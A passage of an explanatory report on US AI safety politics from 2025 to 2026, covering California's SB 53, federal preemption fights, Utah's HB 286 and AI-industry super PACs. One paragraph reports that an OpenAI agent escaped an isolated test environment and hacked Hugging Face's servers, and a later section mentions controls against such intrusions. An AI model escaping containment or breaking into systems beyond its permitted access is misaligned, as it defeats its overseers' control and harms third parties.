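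The companies reacted much more mildly to SB 53 than they had to SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, and Meta later called it a positive step. OpenAI neither endorsed it nor openly called for its defeat, but in August it urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they followed comparable federal or European ones. Google left the public argument mainly to trade groups, two of which, the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz praised some provisions for startups but objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI.

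The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, almost the same margin as the year before. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. He described the new law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Comparing the two bills

The second column of the table describes the signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

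| | SB 1047 (vetoed, 2024) | SB 53 (signed, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations, at any cost |
| Developers covered | All developers of covered models | Main duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
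| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | No |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required, but developers must describe their use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for later violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
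| Computing clusters | Must identify large customers | No duties |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, including contractors | Employees who work on severe safety risks |
| Risks from internal use | No regular reports | Regular summaries to the state, by default every three months |

The main difference between the bills is that SB 1047 set a standard of conduct, while SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer's precautions inadequate, whereas SB 53 leaves the precautions to the developer. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly. A company that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty, which gives it some reason to promise less, but the maximum of $1 million is tiny for a company with revenue above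 $500 million. SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in one respect, because it requires regular reports on the risks of models that a company uses internally, where the public can't see them.

Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 explain little of the difference between it and SB 53. He criticized SB 1047 for regulating only the largest models, yet SB 53 has the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for an even smaller group of companies. A well-funded laboratory with a powerful model but few sales escapes most of those duties. He also criticized SB 1047 for ignoring how and where a system is used, which SB 53 ignores too. SB 53 mostly dropped the provisions that would have cost developers the most: the duty of care, the audits, the shutdown requirement and the large penalties.

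One would expect this pattern if industry pressure had shaped the second bill, but the experts' report explains part of it. The report emphasized transparency, and Wiener had good reason to follow it because the governor had commissioned it. The report does not explain why mandatory audits were dropped, since the experts saw value in outside assessment. According to the law firm Steptoe, the final law left out stricter requirements from earlier proposals, including audits and a "kill switch."

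One provision of SB 53 closely resembles a request from OpenAI. The provision lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, if the federal standard is at least as strict. It is narrower than what OpenAI had asked for, because it covers only incident reports and makes no allowance for European rules. If OpenAI did secure the provision, it did so by arguing for it in a letter. A nonprofit could also have written such a letter, though it might have waited longer for an answer.

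Money is therefore at best a partial explanation. Legislators supported the two bills by similar margins, so there is little sign that the companies bought votes in Sacramento. The companies benefited from a governor who was willing to veto a strong bill, and Wiener had to write the next one with that in mind.

In July 2026, within a year of SB 53's passage, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. SB 53's narrower definitions did not cover the attack, and Wiener now considers narrowing the law a mistake, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily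 injury, and its definition of catastrophic harm starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours whenever a covered model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified, though OpenAI could have disputed how much it increased the risk. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident, alleging that its practices were a public nuisance.

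### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin at his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, formerly Encode Justice, a nonprofit with three full-time staff that had co-sponsored SB 1047 and was working on SB 53. In an account published in October, Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees about the bill.

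OpenAI issued the subpoena in its lawsuit with Musk, who was trying to stop the company from converting to a for-profit. Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side. Kwon replied publicly that the brief raised a fair question about who was funding Encode. He also said that subpoenas are routine in litigation and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only asked that it match other standards. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the case to intimidate its critics. Encode refused to hand over any documents.

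OpenAI subpoenaed at least six other nonprofits that had criticized it, mostly over its restructuring rather than SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small watchdog, said that OpenAI had asked for the group's communications with journalists and congressional offices, and that insurers later refused to cover the group because of the dispute. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the company's conduct "doesn't seem great."

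Kwon's explanation accounts well enough for the questions about Musk's money but poorly for the demand for messages about SB 53, because a state transparency bill had little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas burdened the nonprofits more than the company. A large corporation can easily afford months of legal argument, while a group with three employees loses time it would have spent on the bill. Even so, Encode kept working on SB 53, and the bill passed.

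### Wiener's run for Congress

Wiener ran in 2026 for the San Francisco seat that Pelosi was giving up. Most of the AI money that reporters traced in the race came from the safety side. Mission Local (2026) reports that Public First Action gave $500,000 in the spring to the Abundant Future PAC, which spent $764,000 attacking Saikat Chakrabarti, one of Wiener's rivals. Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, which had organized startups against SB 1047, also donated to the PAC. Tan and Public First Action were on opposite sides of AI regulation, so Tan probably donated because of other issues in San Francisco politics.

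New India Abroad reported that Chakrabarti, who had put nearly $10 million of his own money into his campaign, accused Wiener of watering down AI regulation after meeting the industry's lobbyists. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, but the accusation leaves out that SB 1047 was vetoed after Wiener got it through both houses.

Wiener's opponent in November was Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed. Both candidates wanted to rein in AI but disagreed about how, so voters did not have a clear choice for or against regulation (Pho 2026, *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*). In October Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million behind Wiener, which might have exceeded everything Chan's campaign had raised (Zhou 2026, *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*). At a debate that week, Chan questioned whether Wiener could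 be independent of such backers, and he pointed to his record of regulating AI (Zhou 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*).

It is less clear than headlines suggested that the $3 million was Anthropic's money. By then Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million in two donations, on the condition that the group spend it only on public education and policy work, not elections (Anthropic, 2026). If the group kept to that condition, the money for Wiener came from other donors. A restricted gift can still help a campaign indirectly, by freeing unrestricted money that the group would otherwise have had to spend on other work.

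Wiener led Chan by 57 percent to 43 in the first batch of results (Gilman and Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race*) and went on to win (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*). Campaign filings show at least $18 million in spending to support him and $5 million to support Chan (Zhou and Gilman, 2026, *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole*). The reported $3 million from Public First Action would be about a sixth of the spending for Wiener. He might well have won without it, since he was the favorite to finish first in the primary before that money arrived, and Zhou and Gilman also credit his experience and early start. He will enter the House with more experience of AI legislation than almost any other member, but as a freshman he will have little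 say over which bills get a vote, a limit that *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (Pho, 2026) discusses.

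## The drive to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

SB 53 was one of about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing House Democrats. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, so Congress could cancel most of these measures with a single act. For an AI company, getting one law through Congress is far cheaper than fighting bills in fifty state capitals, and a federal ban on state AI laws would also bind legislatures that haven't acted yet. Safety advocates could lose years of state work, and their main protection is that a bill is much easier to block in Congress than to pass.

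### The argument over fifty sets of rules

AI companies have a good case for a single national rule, at least on how developers build models. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere. Making separate versions for California and Texas would be expensive, so the developer ends up following the strictest state's rules nationwide, and people in other states live under a policy made by legislators they didn't elect. If two states define a safety incident differently, developers pay lawyers to reconcile the definitions without making anyone safer. Startups can afford this less easily than Google can. The federal government also has intelligence agencies and a foreign policy, which matter for problems such as other countries stealing models. In March 2026 the White House called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans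 press national AI framework to preempt states*.

Many opponents of preemption also wanted a federal standard. They objected that the 2025 proposals would block state laws and put nothing in their place, leaving what the Progressive Caucus called an "unnecessary regulatory vacuum."

The companies' warning of fifty conflicting state regimes is also exaggerated for frontier safety. California's SB 53 and Utah's bill HB 286 both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above about $500 million, and allow 15 days to report most incidents. Legislators have been copying one another, but the next state may not, so the companies' worry is reasonable even though the conflict so far has been small.

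### The ten-year moratorium

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill that carried much of President Trump's domestic agenda. Duffy's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* reports that the moratorium would have kept states from enforcing many existing laws, including those on sexually explicit and political deepfakes. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen counted at least 200 such laws. Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* reports that the moratorium would also have stopped more than 1,000 pending state bills.

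The moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also supported it. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, was its leading advocate in the Senate.

A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But a budget bill's provisions must affect federal spending or revenue. This is probably why Senate Republicans tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants, so that a state that regulated AI would risk losing the money. The link helped the moratorium fit the budget rules but gave senators from states that needed broadband another reason to oppose it.

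Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now*. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republican senators valued their own states' AI laws and some worried about the broadband grants. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, argued that the moratorium would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. She and Cruz then agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws.

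The compromise satisfied few critics. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. She feared companies would use it to avoid lawsuits as well as regulation. Blackburn abandoned the deal during an all-night session and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium altogether. Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

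The opposition was less solid than that margin suggests. Only one senator voted to keep the provision, so almost everyone who had supported it must have voted to remove it once it was going to lose. It is more telling that Cruz could not assemble a majority for it in a Republican Senate, even with the White House and some of the world's richest companies behind him.

Safety advocates also do not deserve most of the credit for the result. The moratorium was so broad that it threatened anyone with a stake in state authority, from governors to attorneys general who wanted to prosecute the makers of deepfakes. Many of these officials had little interest in catastrophic risks from frontier models. Safety advocates benefited from a coalition they could never have paid for, but they could not count on it to oppose a narrower ban on frontier safety laws alone.

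### The defense bill

The second attempt came that November. On the 17th, news outlets reported that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense authorization bill, and Trump publicly backed the idea the next day, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the effort, which was meant to head off regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). The timing and targets fit counter-mobilization well, since Newsom had signed SB 53 less than two months earlier and the RAISE Act was awaiting a decision from New York's governor.

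Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members who dislike one provision hesitate to vote against the whole bill. Attaching preemption to it also limits debate. MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA* that neither chamber had included preemption in the version it passed, and that Scalise's side had published no text. MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group whose president, Brad Carson, also helps lead the safety network. The complaint about secrecy was still fair, because nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws would survive.

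Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors resisted the measure, according to Neenan (2025). MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* reports that parents' groups, unions, religious leaders and state legislators also campaigned against it. Scalise conceded on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said supporters were looking at other places, according to Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

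The AI policy newsletter Transformer wrote in *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* that the second defeat might hurt the industry more than the first. The headline was too confident about preemption in general, but the two failures showed that Congress would not readily ban state AI laws without getting something in return. Later proposals offered more.

### The executive order of December 2025

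Nine days after Scalise's concession, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and objects to "50 discordant State ones." A president can't repeal a state law by order, so Trump told federal agencies to use their existing powers.

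| Agency | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court | 30 days |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| Commerce Department | Make states on that list ineligible for leftover federal broadband money | 90 days |
| All agencies with discretionary grants | Consider denying grants to states that pass such laws, unless they agree not to enforce them | None |
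| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides state ones | 90 days after the list |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful output | 90 days |

In these lawsuits, the federal government could argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules, but judges would decide whether it does. The order also directed the Commerce Department to look for laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. That wording could easily cover transparency laws like SB 53.

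The threat to funding could work faster than a lawsuit because a legislature has to weigh it before voting. States expected to have a combined $21 billion in broadband money left after paying for their construction projects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise*. But the broadband penalty and the communications commission's proceeding both depended on a list from the Commerce Department, which missed its deadline, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Without the list, no state was formally ineligible.

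The order had some effect anyway. Virginia lawmakers held back on AI bills in their 2026 session because of the threat to broadband money, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients. Nationally, though, the number of state AI bills kept rising, and members of both parties introduced them.

The order's exemption for child-safety laws applies only to the legislation that Trump asked two advisers to draft. The sections on lawsuits and funding have no such exemption, which soon mattered in Utah.

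### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google sales manager, introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, for Utah's 2026 session. The bill would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office. If they ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach, they would also have had to publish a plan for protecting children. Whistleblowers would have gained the right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

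A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo to the majority leader of the Utah Senate. The one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calls the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times, urging him to drop the bill and telling him that no change would satisfy them.

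The administration gave little public explanation. The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when asked (KUER, 2026). Utah House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand some of the worries about states legislating on national security. ParentsRISE!, an online safety campaign group that includes parents whose children died from online harms, wrote to Utah's leaders in support of the bill. The group complained that the White House had offered neither legal arguments nor amendments (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*).

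The House majority leader had the bill "circled", or set aside, during floor debate, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). The House did pass a separate bill by Fiefia that would require companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that they are not talking to a person. Legislators were still willing to regulate AI products used by children, but they did not pass the bill that also covered frontier developers' safety practices.

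Other Republicans objected to the White House's pressure. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, had already argued that states should protect children from AI. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They pointed out that Trump's order exempted laws like these.

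A single sentence from the White House stopped a bill that had unanimous committee support. If AI companies influenced that decision, they did so through access to officials, and their influence would be hard to find in spending records.

Fiefia then ran for the state Senate against Dan McCay, the Republican incumbent, and won the June 23 primary by 7,038 votes to 3,088, according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). He won the seat in November. Fiefia said after the primary that protecting children "will always resonate with Utahns", but voters had many other reasons to choose him. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026) reported that McCay blamed his loss on high prices and his own support for hockey subsidies in Salt Lake City. Two other prominent Republican legislators lost on the same day, including the president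 of the Senate, who had helped approve an unpopular data center. The result is weak evidence that voters wanted HB 286, but better evidence that a Republican could defy Trump's White House on AI and still win a Republican primary easily.

### Offers of a federal standard

On March 20, 2026, the White House released the legislative recommendations that Trump had ordered. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* noted that they were not binding. Under the proposals, states could enforce general child-protection laws but could not regulate AI development or penalize developers for other people's illegal use of their models. The restriction on penalizing developers would rule out much of what SB 1047 tried to do.

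On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a more substantial offer, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would let states regulate how people used AI but not how developers built it. In exchange, large frontier developers would face binding federal duties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

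Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill. According to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, had motivated her to support this one. LawAI favored fixing the draft over rejecting it. It argued that the government was already trying to control frontier models with powers that Congress had not designed for them, and that the affected company had no due process. LawAI therefore considered a federal law worth having even if it temporarily limited the states.

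Carson rejected that bargain. He called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into "a federal ceiling", as Roll Call (2026) reported. A ceiling would stop states from adding the stronger protections that a floor allows, even if new dangers appeared and Congress did nothing. ARI had already begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws, and Build American AI, the industry network's nonprofit, ran ads for a national standard.

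On June 16, a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the freeze. They expected technology companies to use the freeze to challenge many kinds of state laws in court. Their fear was reasonable because building a model is hard to separate from using it. For example, a company accused of breaking a state chatbot law could argue that the missing safeguard was part of the model's design.

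In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the frontier-safety part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require risk-management plans, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The audit requirement would go further than SB 53. But the introduced text would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, except to protect minors. In November, Trahan released a summary of provisions that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the sponsors had not settled whether states could set stricter rules than the federal ones.

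Senators were discussing stricter terms by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. SB 1047 had contained similar provisions.

In little more than a year, preemption proposals had gone from including no federal rules to including some of the strictest that safety advocates had ever sought. The state laws gave advocates and their allies something to bargain with, and the failures of 2025 showed that Congress would not grant companies preemption without something in return. Trahan's account suggests that more capable models also changed some minds. The draft is only an opening position, though, and companies could still try to weaken its duties while keeping the override.

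### Where federal policy stood in December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a preemption law nor binding safety rules for frontier developers. The Trump administration relied mostly on a voluntary accord it had reached with AI companies on September 29. The following week, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

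On December 3 the task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX and announced the first deadlines under the accord. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. The companies must also announce by then how they will introduce controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board "will aim" to review compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

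The accord calls for outside audits, which SB 53 does not require. But the companies hire the auditors, and their own boards review the results. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The accord also leaves state laws in force.

Trump's stated policy leaves little room for making such commitments compulsory. In his December 2025 order, printed in the Federal Register, he wrote that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." That position makes a federal bargain harder to reach. Congress has twice declined to override state laws when no federal rules were offered in their place, and strict rules like those senators discussed in September would be hard to reconcile with his order. Bills that haven't passed, including the FRONTIER Act,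 expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to start again after the November elections changed control of Congress.

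## The Leading the Future super PACs and their strategy

Leading the Future registered with the FEC on August 15, 2025, about six weeks after the Senate voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Congress had refused to override state AI laws, so the group set out to change who was elected to Congress and the state legislatures.

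Leading the Future went public on August 26 with an announced $100 million and plans to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. It promised to oppose politicians and others who support policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, as well as the policies themselves. Two political consultants run it. Zac Moffatt heads a conservative consulting firm, Targeted Victory, and was digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer and the former New York governor Andrew Cuomo. They told the Wall Street Journal that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of rules, and that their group would be "the counterforce."

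Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, has argued that the network is a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, but the dates don't fit this as an explanation of the launch. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, after Leading the Future had already collected its first $25 million, and gave its first $20 million to Public First Action the following February. Its support for SB 1047 had been limited to Amodei's lukewarm letter to Newsom. The defeat of the moratorium, the passage of the RAISE Act in June and the expansion of SB 53 in July fit the timing much better. Chamber of Progress, as a technology trade group, also has a reason to present the fight as a quarrel between two AI companies. Kovacevich's claim is more plausible for 2026, when the two networks were spending against each other.

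### Who pays for it

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its FEC filing for 2025, lists $50.1 million in contributions. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million on August 22, and the filing attributes half to each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, gave $100,000. OpenAI itself is not listed as a donor.

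The firm and its founders gave another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The table also lists two smaller gifts that went directly to the affiliated super PACs. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Donor | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | 25.0 | – | 25.0 |
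| Ron Conway, investor (to Think Big) | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, linked to Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale (to American Mission) | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
| Perplexity | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| Total | 50.85 | 25.0 | 75.85 |

The three super PACs raised a combined $75.8 million, which matches the figure in Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a tracker run by Molly White. Two thirds of the money came from one investment firm and nearly all the rest from one couple.

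Some published totals are much higher. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a nonprofit that works on campaign finance law, put the network's funding at over $125 million. It lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and $50 million from their firm. But this counts the same $50 million twice, because the filings show each gift once under the firm and again under the two men. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, also gives $125 million and seems to make the same mistake. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses FEC data, shows that Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million by the end of March, including interest.

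In April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, roughly $65 million above the total in federal filings. The difference may consist of pledges, gifts to its nonprofit, or money for state committees. CNBC (2026) reported in July that the two AI networks had raised over $200 million between them, a figure that also came from the groups.

Little of that money had reached the lead super PAC by summer. Leading the Future began the second quarter with $51.1 million, transferred $20 million to its affiliates and ended with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, so it can hardly have raised anything in those three months. In October a spokesperson for Public First, a rival, said that the network's "biggest backers are walking away." Public First has an interest in saying so, and the donors, who had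 given $75 million, may only have paused.

### How the network spends it

Leading the Future funds other groups to buy election advertisements instead of buying them itself. By November 2026 it had given $20 million to American Mission, which supports Republicans, and $20 million to Think Big, which supports Democrats. The two groups' mission statements are almost identical apart from the party. Having two groups lets the network appeal to each party's voters under a different name, and neither name mentions AI.

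The network also has a committee for state elections in Florida, American Mission Florida, which received $3 million in early 2026 and supported Byron Donalds for governor. Late in the campaign, the network added another federal super PAC, Building the Future, which spent $2.5 million to support Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, according to Transformer.

The three main super PACs used about two thirds of their first $24.7 million in spending on federal candidates to support friendly candidates in both parties. They spent the other $8 million opposing Democrats.

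Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, tries to shape public opinion. At its launch in October 2025, it planned to spend millions of dollars promoting federal regulation in place of state rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Its director, Nathan Leamer, told Politico that the most effective messages would be about reviving American manufacturing and giving consumers useful tools. In May 2026, Wired reported that the group was paying lifestyle influencers to promote American AI and present Chinese AI as a threat.

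The cost of this campaign is not public. NOTUS reported that Leading the Future gave the nonprofit Build American AI $5 million in 2025, but the super PAC's filing shows that it spent only $11 million that year, $10 million of which went to American Mission and Think Big. If the filing is accurate, Leading the Future gave Build American AI at most about $1 million in 2025, and any larger sums must have come later or from other donors, whom the nonprofit doesn't have to name.

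### The Delaware companies

American Mission and Think Big route almost all their spending through two new companies. In its May complaint to the FEC, the Campaign Legal Center calculated that about 94 percent of American Mission's spending had gone to Summit Ridge Media Group and about 97 percent of Think Big's to Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither has a website, and neither appears to have clients outside the network. The super PACs reported paying them for a wide range of services, including polling, television advertising, text messages and banking fees.

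These payments had passed $30 million by late October 2026, according to an Intercept analysis that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes.

Federal law requires a super PAC to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, but under FEC advice from 1983, it doesn't have to list its contractors' subcontractors. That exception applies only if the contractor is separate from the committee, negotiates with it at arm's length, and expects to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern meet none of these conditions and merely pass money to the firms that do the work.

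The complaint's evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong. A company a few weeks old, with no public presence and one or two related clients, is unlikely to conduct polls, film advertisements and buy airtime on its own. The law is less clear, since in 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against a different committee, partly because they thought the duty to name subcontractors applied only when the company in the middle was a mere conduit. Leading the Future has said its tactics are legal. The FEC currently has too few members to decide the case.

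The companies hide who works for the network, but not who funds it. In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, the Campaign Legal Center suggests that some consultants may not want the public to know they work for an AI group, and that others could lose business if politicians learned they were helping both parties. The secrecy also makes the ban on coordinating with candidates harder to enforce, because a super PAC can break the ban by sharing a consultant with a campaign, and outsiders can't check for shared consultants without their names.

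### Perplexity's contribution

Perplexity's $100,000 gift raises a separate legal question, because federal contractors may not give to super PACs. In November 2025, three months after the gift, Perplexity agreed to provide its service to federal agencies for 25 cents per agency, according to the GSA (2025), which handles much of the government's purchasing.

Perplexity's gift came before the deal, so the dates alone do not show a violation. But the ban can also apply to a company still seeking federal work. Washington Examiner's *Millions in possibly illegal contributions have flooded politics this year* (2025) reports that Suffolk Construction gave $200,000 to a super PAC while it was bidding on and carrying out federal contracts. The FEC fined it $34,000. Whether Perplexity broke the ban would depend largely on when its talks with the government began. A fine of that size would matter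 little to either side, and Perplexity's gift was about 0.2 percent of what Leading the Future raised that year.

### Meta's super PACs and Innovation Council Action

Meta's own super PACs focus on state politics. One, the bipartisan American Technology Excellence Project, aims partly to counter state AI regulation, according to a CNN report carried by KION. Another, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on candidates there, according to Particle News.

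Meta spends its money in state politics, where safety advocates are strongest and have won their laws. State legislative campaigns usually cost far less than campaigns for Congress, so the $45 million that Meta put into one of its committees could affect many more races than it could in federal elections. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cites a count of $107 million raised by AI-focused committees, but that count covers only federal races and so excludes this money.

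Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that David Sacks supports, is closer to the White House than Leading the Future is. It planned to score members of Congress on how far they support President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. Leading the Future helps Democrats as well as Republicans, and NBC News reported in October 2025 that its launch had irked the White House. Republicans who disagree with Trump about state AI laws may therefore face opposition from Innovation Council Action even if Leading the Future leaves them alone.

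### The crypto model

Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Fairshake raised a very large fund, spent it against candidates who wanted strict crypto regulation, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and she lost. It also helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a leading critic of crypto.

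Neither defeat proves that the money was decisive. Porter was running against Adam Schiff, a better-funded Democrat, and Brown was seeking reelection in a state that Trump won easily. But whatever the reasons Porter and Brown lost, other politicians could see that criticizing crypto might bring heavy spending against them.

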